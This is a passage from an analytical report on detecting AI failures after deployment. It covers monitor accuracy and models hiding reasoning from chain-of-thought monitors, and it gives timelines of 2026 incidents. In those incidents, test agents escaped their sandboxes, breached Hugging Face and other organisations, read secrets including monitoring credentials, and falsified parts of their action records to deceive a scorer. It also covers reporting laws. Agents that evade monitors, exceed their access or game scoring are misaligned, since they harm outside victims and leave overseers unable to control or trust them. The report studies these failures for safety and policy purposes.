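Outside experiments give some idea of how accurate such monitors can be. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes 17 scenarios in which an agent had an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 87% on the measure used for the sepsis model, on which guessing would score 50%. To catch most of the sabotage, a monitor of that quality would have to flag more than one in five harmless actions. If there were 10,000 harmless actions a day, it would raise over 2,000 false alarms daily.

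Monitors newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, are probably better, but so are newer agents. METR gave agents a hidden second task alongside an ordinary one and had another model look for it. Its *Progress Report* (2026) shows that the monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps the old monitor may therefore detect a smaller share of failures.

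Scale AI also reports that detection was nearly perfect when the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning. This only works if the reasoning is informative.

### When the chain of thought shows less

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that the accompanying technical document describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

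The technical document quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* separates tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection from tests in which it did not. When pushed, Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and it considers the model better behaved than Sol overall.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which OpenAI cites as evidence of better behaviour. Giving both models the same kind of work makes the comparison fairer, but the result is still hard to interpret because the number of flags depends on the monitor's recall as well as on the model's behaviour. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor's recall was 60% for Sol and 30% for Astra, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving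 any better. This is probably not the whole explanation, since OpenAI has other tests that point to an improvement. But a developer can't treat fewer flags as evidence of better behaviour unless it has measured recall again for the new model.

A less informative chain of thought can also give less warning. If an agent writes down its plan to delete a test that its code has failed, a fast monitor could block the deletion. Without a written plan, the monitor has to rely on the agent's commands and on network logs, which often show a problem only after harm has begun.

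OpenAI found in 2025 that when it penalised models for reasoning about cheating, they mostly went on cheating and hid their intentions. According to Diario TI, OpenAI therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged and keeps the example when a monitor flags something during training. This keeps the reasoning useful for monitoring, but training can then reward the behaviour that the monitor flagged.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it produces a word, so more of the work can happen in numbers that people can't read. Other companies may have the same problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, warned that others might take such designs further even if OpenAI does not (Fortune, 2026). He urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard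 for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their chain of thought. Probes are one candidate, but OpenAI is still evaluating how well its own probes work on unfamiliar misbehaviour. For now, monitors that rely mainly on the chain of thought are less dependable for Astra than they were for Sol.

### Looking for patterns without reading conversations

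Some failures appear only when someone compares many conversations, as with the benefits assistant's extra wrong answers. This is difficult because businesses often don't want a developer's staff to read what they send.

OpenAI offers some business customers an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which it does not keep their requests or the model's answers after processing them, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. Automatic safeguards can still examine requests as they arrive, but only one at a time.

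In August 2026, OpenAI previewed an addition called Private Safety Processing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that the content stays either on the customer's own machines or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Software looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a short signal that names the type of activity but doesn't include the text. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the customer.

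This could catch activity that looks harmless one request at a time, but it also makes errors harder to correct. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check whether an alarm is false. The customer can investigate and share the details if it wants to appeal, but a customer that is misusing the model has no reason to help. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse without looking at your data* points out that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false positives. The previews also gave no figures for recall or speed. Since the system looks for misuse, nothing suggests that it would notice if the benefits assistant began giving honest users more wrong answers.

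### Reading a sample and listening to users

Human review of a random sample of conversations is slow, but it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what will go wrong. A reviewer who expects rude answers may find invented legal advice instead. A random sample is also the simplest way to estimate how common a failure is, because the choice of conversations doesn't depend on what an automatic monitor can detect.

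Reading a sample of conversations is a poor way to find rare failures. If experts read 500 conversations a day and a particular failure occurs in one in 10,000, they will see it about once every 20 days on average. If it occurs in one in a million, they will see it about once every five and a half years.

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially with long records. In Scale AI's study, people spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript and scored 65%, while the best model scored 87% on the same measure. At that pace, a reviewer would finish fewer than five records in an eight-hour day, compared with the 100 short flags a day assumed earlier for chatbot conversations. Sampling agents' work for human review may therefore be impractical unless software first narrows down what people have to read.

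Users can sometimes notice failures that reviewers would miss, because they know what they wanted and whether the result worked. They don't have to file a complaint, since a reply such as "I told you not to change that file" is already in the conversation log. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to detect from users' responses in ordinary conversations that the assistant did something wrong, and to work out what it was.

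The method depends on users realising that something is wrong while they are still talking to the assistant. Someone who believes a false answer may thank the assistant, and someone who gives up may close the window. People can complain formally later, once they discover the problem, but they also have to know that an AI system was involved and where to report it. Users of the benefits assistant might not complain until they had missed the deadline.

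Near misses are even less likely to produce a complaint, since nobody has suffered a loss. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses to detect danger, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

### Drift in predictive models

A model like the sepsis predictor produces a number, so a hospital can monitor it with statistics and doesn't need anyone to read its output. The usual concern is drift, meaning a change after deployment that makes the model less suited to its work. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter on AI in academic medical centres, distinguishes three kinds:

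- Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, for instance when a hospital starts to receive older patients.
- Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the same test results could indicate a different illness from the year before.
- A data pipeline failure is a technical change that alters what reaches the model, such as the lost temperature readings.

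#### When outcomes are known

The most direct check compares the model's scores with what happened to the patients. The chapter suggests measuring accuracy monthly for each demographic group and checking quarterly whether predicted risks match actual rates.

A month may not provide enough cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients in a month, 50 of whom develop sepsis, and that its model has a true accuracy of 80% on the usual measure. By a standard approximation, the measured figure will fall between about 73% and 87% in most months. For a group of 200 patients with ten cases, the range is about 63% to 97%. The hospital could miss a serious decline in the model's accuracy for that group for months, or spend time investigating a decline that didn't happen. Combining several months of data gives a more precise figure but takes longer.

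Treatment can also make a model that helps patients look less accurate than one that doctors ignore. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, that useful alert may look like a false alarm in the records.

These checks can come years late if nobody does them routinely, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. A hospital also can't rely on another hospital's results, because an alert threshold that works at one hospital may miss too many cases at another.

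#### When outcomes are not known

A hospital can also compare a model's recent inputs, scores and alerts with those from a period when the model worked well. It doesn't have to wait for diagnoses, so it can detect a broken data feed within hours if it checks often enough.

Researchers did this type of check retrospectively when they counted Epic's sepsis alerts from early in the pandemic. A weekly chart would have made the 43% rise obvious to the hospitals at the time, but it wouldn't have shown the cause.

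Concept drift is harder to find this way because the inputs and scores can look the same as before, even though the scores now mean something different. The model still produces them with the same apparent confidence. Only outcomes, or people who see the patients, can reveal the problem.

*Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends tracking, weekly or monthly, how often clinicians reject the model's advice. A high rate can mean that the model is inaccurate and the clinicians have noticed, or that it is accurate but the software presents its advice badly. Somebody has to ask the clinicians which it is. A low rate doesn't prove that the model is accurate, because clinicians may accept advice without checking it.

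The chapter also advises hospitals to decide before deployment what result would make them switch a model off. Otherwise a committee may spend months debating whether a fall from 80% to 74% is serious, while the model keeps running.

### What a better classifier cannot see

A better classifier raises recall for the activity that it examines, but it can't help with activity that never reaches it.

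When someone runs a downloadable model on their own computer, the developer receives neither the requests nor the answers. The developer can supply a classifier with the model, but whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out. A hospital that uses such a model can monitor it, and outside researchers can test the same version, but neither will see what happens on everyone else's machines. If the developer learns of a fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot switch off the copies people already have.

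Customers whose data the developer doesn't retain are a less extreme case, because software can still check their requests as they arrive. Investigating a failure later is harder. Suppose a benefits office discovers in March that a January update made its assistant less accurate. The developer has no January conversations to re-check, so it can't tell who received a wrong answer. The office may be able to, but only if it kept its own records.

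OpenAI's monitoring of agents outside the company has this limitation too. According to Diario TI, OpenAI keeps its promises to customers not to retain data, which can leave the monitor with less context. The monitor also covers requests that use tools through the Responses API, but not through Chat Completions, another of the company's programming interfaces. OpenAI could extend the monitor to Chat Completions, but giving it the missing context would require changing those promises or getting Private Safety Processing to work well.

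Other failures can't be recognised from the system's records, even when those records are complete. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot how long she has to challenge an eviction, get the wrong deadline and thank it for the help. The developer may store the whole conversation and still see only a satisfied user, while the harm appears weeks later in a court file. *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes a similar problem in medical schools, where students can hand in AI-generated work that meets every stated requirement without learning to reason about patients. The school would need a different kind of exam to detect this.

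Sidhu and colleagues conclude that developers and their customers may be unable to detect some incidents whose effects are spread across many people. These incidents are then noticed only if the people affected report them, and those reports may first reach a help desk, a newspaper or the police.

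## How long detection took in recent incidents

The most detailed public record of a slow detection concerns OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the main events, many of them to the minute, and describes the warnings OpenAI's staff received and what they decided. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction of the attack, so the dates of the breach don't depend on OpenAI's account alone.

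### Three warnings before the breach

The agents were working in training and test environments meant to restrict their internet access and keep them apart from one another. On 26 May, some of them got onto the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended. Around that date, an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they shouldn't, and saw one taking part in a message board that agents had improvised on a shared system. OpenAI has not reported any decision to stop the work at that point.

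A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. They also found that the agents were using the shared system as a message board and a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and it continued.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared system, and it failed. Another alert followed on 5 July, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the system. OpenAI switched the system off, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses it had found. It reported a flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. A rebuilt system was running by 01:16 UTC that morning, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, so the repair had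 held for less than two days.

The breach of Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July. OpenAI's staff had received their first three warnings 46, 14 and 6 days earlier.

Detection time could also be measured from an earlier event. The first known case of an agent writing its own file to the shared system dates from 20 April, 82 days before the breach. On 26 May, agents also used strangers' exposed credentials to write to accounts on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that this led to the July attack, but it was already an incident because the agents crossed a boundary by using strangers' accounts. None of these earlier events looks alarming enough on its own for someone to have predicted a break-in at another company. The 5 July alert is different because by then responders knew that agents had taken control of a system they were only supposed to use.

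### From the breach to the disclosure

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained confidential settings, including credentials, from one of Hugging Face's production servers. By 16:07 they were running commands on the company's servers, and at 00:50 on Monday they were downloading private source code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which ends at 14:14 on Monday. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that the security team had cut the agents' network access by then.

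Containment therefore took about 58 hours from the first loss of data. If Hugging Face had cut off access 14 hours sooner, it could have kept that source code private. It would have had to act much faster to stop agents from spreading through several of its internal systems, because that stage took under 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

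Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but noze explains that the company had not ranked the alerts highly enough for staff to connect them at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. These accounts are consistent only if "detecting" refers to the first signals rather than to when somebody understood them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions that the intrusion spread over a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious signals to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have delayed its response.

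The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into five datasets that held solutions to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected.

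At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems. Responders had to work out what to switch off, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

At first, nobody at OpenAI connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they recognised what had happened by combining it. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

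OpenAI took 8 days from the start of the breach to detect anything suspicious, 9 to make the connection and 10 to disclose it. Counting from 9 July, the date of the first actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction, adds two days to each figure and includes the agents' preparations outside Hugging Face's systems.

By OpenAI's own dates, it was unaware of the incident for nine of the ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline, and it told Hugging Face on the day it found out. The headline could give the impression that OpenAI withheld the news for all ten days. Because a company can't report an incident it hasn't recognised, faster disclosure rules would have made almost no difference here.

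Full containment took longer than disclosure. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

### Signal or recognition

OpenAI had warning signs before the breach. An internal team saw the behaviour in May, and the June responders correctly identified its source and the message board but misjudged what the behaviour meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

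OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it six weeks earlier, in May, and responders had traced it the previous week. The detection delay therefore continued after the May team saw the board.

The mistake was probably easier to make because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into things, so an alert about a break-in looks like the test working as planned. Staff needed to ask whether the agent was attacking its assigned target or something else, which they couldn't tell from the alert alone.

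Pressure to release models on time may have mattered too. Months before the breach, two employees emailed executives with concerns that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on schedule. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The reporters saw the messages but relied on unnamed employees for what happened after they were sent. The emails suggest that executives knew about a gap in monitoring, though they don't show that anyone foresaw this particular attack.

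No alert at OpenAI led anyone to the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way, because OpenAI's monitors for misbehaving models did not cover these tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents were not subtle, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as out of scope. A monitor that covered the tests would have been expected to catch about seven of the attacking agents even if it detected only one in a hundred.

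The alert on 19 July does little to change this, because it concerned later activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure that was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face. Without that later activity, the delay would have lasted until Hugging Face's investigators identified the source or OpenAI discovered it some other way. The 8-day delay was therefore partly a matter of luck, and it is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could have detected an attack on another company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also judges the monitoring inadequate, because it failed to alert the researchers running the test.

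### Would the missing safeguards have raised the alarm?

OpenAI ran the tests without several protections it uses in its products, to measure the models' full capabilities. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim that the agents had gone rogue. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in KANW's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026).

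OpenAI's technical report makes two claims about what other safeguards would have done, and they are easy to run together.

OpenAI has assessed whether protections that already existed in July would have flagged the models' actions. It says that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' output on ExploitGym as unsafe. It also ran preliminary experiments on records from the incident using "auto-review", in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record that OpenAI tried. OpenAI doesn't say when any of these flags would have occurred, so we can't tell how much sooner anyone would have known about the incident.

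The classifiers are weak evidence in any case. They look for dangerous cybersecurity work, which is what ExploitGym consists of, so they would presumably have flagged agents that were doing what the test asked. If they had been switched on, they might have prevented the breach by making the test impossible to run. But they would have produced a great many false alarms if used to detect that an agent had left its assigned target. Auto-review is more promising because it judges individual actions and can hold them back, although "most" doesn't specify which actions it would have let through.

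The other claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. Agents had reached the internet about 76 hours before the breach, so there was time for such a warning to work.

If the page had come 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, it could have protected Hugging Face but might still have come too late for another organisation. According to OpenAI's list of events, at 08:30 on 9 July agents first ran code inside an application that this organisation had hosted with Modal, a cloud company. That was 44 hours before the first loss of data at Hugging Face.

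OpenAI made both counterfactual claims with hindsight, and the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research were not responsible for confirming the claims in its report. One complication is that in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The agents were trying to deceive the test's automatic scorer, not people, and they did not seem interested in hiding their reasoning, which makes OpenAI's claim about chain-of-thought monitoring more believable.

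A bigger doubt is whether staff would have acted on the page. On 27 June, they received an alert, investigated it, identified the cause and let the test run. A page on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if they had decided differently. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule probably matters at least as much as the new monitor, because the 27 June alert was genuine and the rule would have stopped the test.

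### Whether a test run counts as deployment

OpenAI stresses that the agents ran in test settings that differ from its products, and that the model that did most of the work was a research prototype it never intended to release. By that reasoning, the failure happened before deployment and does not belong in a discussion of monitoring after deployment.

The Hugging Face attack arguably belongs here because the agents had real tools and reached real systems, which counts as internal deployment in the broad sense. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, took part alongside the unreleased prototype, and the damage did not depend on which model had been released. If monitoring duties begin at release, a developer can run its most capable and least restricted models with the weakest oversight.

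Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames for the breach. Whether the law required OpenAI to report the incident is a separate question from whether anyone should have been monitoring for it.

Developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and test environments are meant to make failures harmless. Treating every failed test as an incident would make the serious ones harder to find. This supports using a different threshold inside a closed environment, but monitoring is still needed there. On 26 May the environment was no longer closed, and OpenAI's staff could see that.

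### Other agents that left their tests

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) went wrong in a similar way but did far less damage. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the test, which began on 25 July and used simulated networks for agents to attack. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools, but did not explain what else they could use it for. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

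AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Detection took at most three days, and possibly much less, because the first event could have come well after the test began. One of the two OpenAI events involved reusing a credential that another company's agent had left in public, and the other was a failed attempt. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after noticing the transfers. Telling the developer took longer than detecting the problem, the reverse of what happened with Hugging Face.

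Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported another case on 29 July. It had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet, and an agent attacked a real website whose address happened to match that of the test's fictional target. OpenAI's account doesn't say when the attack happened, so the time to detection can't be calculated.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The first breach was in April, 91 to 120 days earlier, depending on the exact date. Software that one of the models published had run on 15 systems by the time of the disclosure. DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all revealed attacks that their models carried out without the companies' knowledge. If Anthropic was unaware of all three breaches when they happened, most of the delay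 was again a failure to notice. But the published dates don't show how long Anthropic took to notice the breaches and how long it then took to disclose them.

The access to the Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, took place on 18 June 2026. It was discovered in August, 44 to 74 days later, and the Australian government heard of it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after the discovery and 84 days after the access. Anything the access exposed had been exposed for at least six weeks before someone could start to limit the damage. The delay after discovery is harder to excuse than the delay before it, because by then somebody knew. A government that runs a health portal can warn patients, check its logs and close an account only after it hears of the problem.

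### Three cases from 2025

In all the incidents above, agents reached systems they were not meant to access, which leaves at least some trace in a log. Among the best-documented cases from 2025, two were quality failures in products with very large numbers of users, and a third was deliberate misuse.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. Some of OpenAI's testers had remarked before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and it went ahead. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something impulsive. Users complained publicly over the weekend, and by 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day.

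Three days is quick, but a very large number of people still got bad answers in that time because the update had gone to everyone within about a day. The testers' remarks were an early signal, much like the internal team's observation in May 2026, and in both cases people with the authority to stop gave more weight to other considerations. A slower release would have limited the harm even without better detection.

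Anthropic had more trouble recognising a decline in the quality of its Claude models. The first of three technical faults began on 5 August 2025 and affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. A routine change on 29 August made the first fault much worse, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users noticed the decline first, but Anthropic found their early complaints hard to tell apart from the usual ones. Its standard tests did not show the decline, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic began releasing a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

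Detecting this fault meant noticing a small change in a failure rate while customers were using the system. At 0.8%, the fault was probably too rare to stand out from ordinary mistakes. Complaints became persuasive only after the rate had grown about twentyfold, so most of the evidence came from the users who were worst affected. The known harm was wasted time and worse code, and users could usually try again.

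GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 but has not published when it began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. By the time Anthropic acted, the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, closing accounts and notifying organisations the group had targeted, and published its findings on 13 November.

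In this case, the developer was monitoring for this kind of misuse and noticed it first. Where users or the victim noticed first, the developer either was not monitoring the activity or was measuring something that did not change. Seven or eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the coverage arithmetic.

### Failures caught in time

A few recorded failures did little damage. AISI contained its runaway agents within an hour of noticing them. OpenAI's monitors flagged the September 2026 escape from a training environment within minutes. On 6 July, before the cybersecurity tests resumed, the repair to OpenAI's system blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses through it.

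There are surely many more such cases, and almost nobody outside the companies hears of them. When someone stops a failure early, there is no victim to contact a journalist, so incident collections that rely on press coverage will miss it. The company also has little to gain from disclosing that its model tried something alarming, especially if people might then ask about attempts it did not catch.

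Companies may not know about their own near misses either. On 8 May 2026, an agent with an impossible task tried to break through to the internet and failed. Without the breach, OpenAI would have had little reason to look for such attempts. It described this one publicly only after the breach led it to review its records, including reasoning and actions from millions of runs.

It is also hard to prove that detecting a failure prevented harm. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face, and the only trace would have been a cancelled test. Nobody could have shown that stopping it prevented a break-in at another company, and somebody might well have counted the decision as a false alarm.

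The published cases therefore make detection look slower and less successful than it is. They also leave out undiscovered failures, whose delays are still growing, and this omission has the opposite effect. Without knowing how many cases of each kind are missing, nobody can use the lags below to estimate how often monitoring works. The lags do show how long a serious failure can last at companies with ample money and staff.

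### The lags compared

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to recognition | Time from recognition to notice | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach, 2026 | OpenAI staff | Signals came 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach; nobody recognised the danger in time | OpenAI told the maker of the shared software about a flaw after one day | Agents had taken control of an internal system |
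| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI: 8 days to an alert, 9 to the connection | Same day to Hugging Face; 1 day to the public | Code run on 41 servers, credentials and private source code taken |
| AISI tests, 2026 | AISI | 3 days at most | 6 days to OpenAI | Misuse of outside accounts and services |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Not the government, which heard later | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days to the government | Access to the portal |
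| Anthropic's three breaches, 2026 | Not clear from the published dates | 91 to 120 days from the first breach to disclosure, both stages together | Included in the previous figure | Three organisations breached; software run on 15 systems |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | OpenAI's monitors | 15 minutes to a flag, 3 more to human review | Not comparable | An agent had reached the internet |
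| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some testers, then users | 3 days | About 2 days to a public explanation | Flattering and sometimes harmful answers to a very large number of users |
| Claude quality faults, 2025 | Users | About 4 weeks; 30 days to the first fault's fix | About 2 weeks to a full public account | Worse answers, in up to 16% of one model's requests |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Start date not public | Within about 10 days to targets; about 2 months to the public | About 30 organisations targeted, a small number breached |

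## What the law makes developers report

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach one day after it understood what had happened, sooner than any AI law would have required. Other developers may be slower. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that set deadlines for reporting failures to a government office, but these laws define a reportable failure narrowly.

### The duties and their dates

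The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

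Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined under SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some of its key definitions match California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

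The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models and high-risk systems separately. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Companies that provide such models must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, turns this phrase into deadlines for a first report:

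- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It depends on rules about which systems count as high-risk. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Even then, the maker of a sepsis model sold in Europe as a medical device would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73,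 and would report harm to patients under the existing rules for medical devices.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Providers of the models | Providers of the systems |
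| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| By when | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
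| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports from the new office | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

### When the clock starts, and who decides

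Each of these deadlines depends on what the developer knows. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's starts when a company learns that its model was involved. New York's would start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), which predates the final amendment. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The 15-day limit prevents a provider from waiting for a long investigation to finish, but it doesn't help if the provider never notices the incident.

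The time from the start of a failure to the report is therefore the detection delay plus the legal deadline. Suppose a developer takes 100 days to notice that its agents have broken into another company's servers. California would receive the report after at most 115 days and New York after at most 103. New York's stricter deadline shortens the total by about a tenth. A monitor that detected the break-in within a week would shorten it by at least 93 days in either state.

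A developer that doesn't look for failures has nothing to report, and it may have a reason not to look, because each failure it discovers could start a reporting deadline and lead to questions from a regulator. SB 53 partly counters this. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and California's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't follow it. But each company writes its own framework, so it can comply with little monitoring if that is all the framework promises.

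The developer is also the first to judge whether a failure meets the legal definition. If it decides that the failure doesn't, California's office receives no incident report to check. Large developers must separately send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could mention failures the developer decided not to report, but they don't have to. An inexpensive improvement would be to make developers keep a list of serious failures they chose not to report, with their reasons, and let the office inspect it.

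### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The Hugging Face breach is a hard case for these definitions because it was serious but happened during an evaluation, and no injuries have been reported. SB 53 was already in force, and it does not limit critical safety incidents to released models. Reports must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. If the models were above the compute threshold, as OpenAI's most capable models presumably are, whether OpenAI had to report the breach depends on whether it fits one of the four kinds of incident that the law defines.

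**Stolen or altered weights.** Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents took credentials, source code and the solutions to cybersecurity tests. Neither company has reported the theft of a frontier model's weights, and no one was injured.

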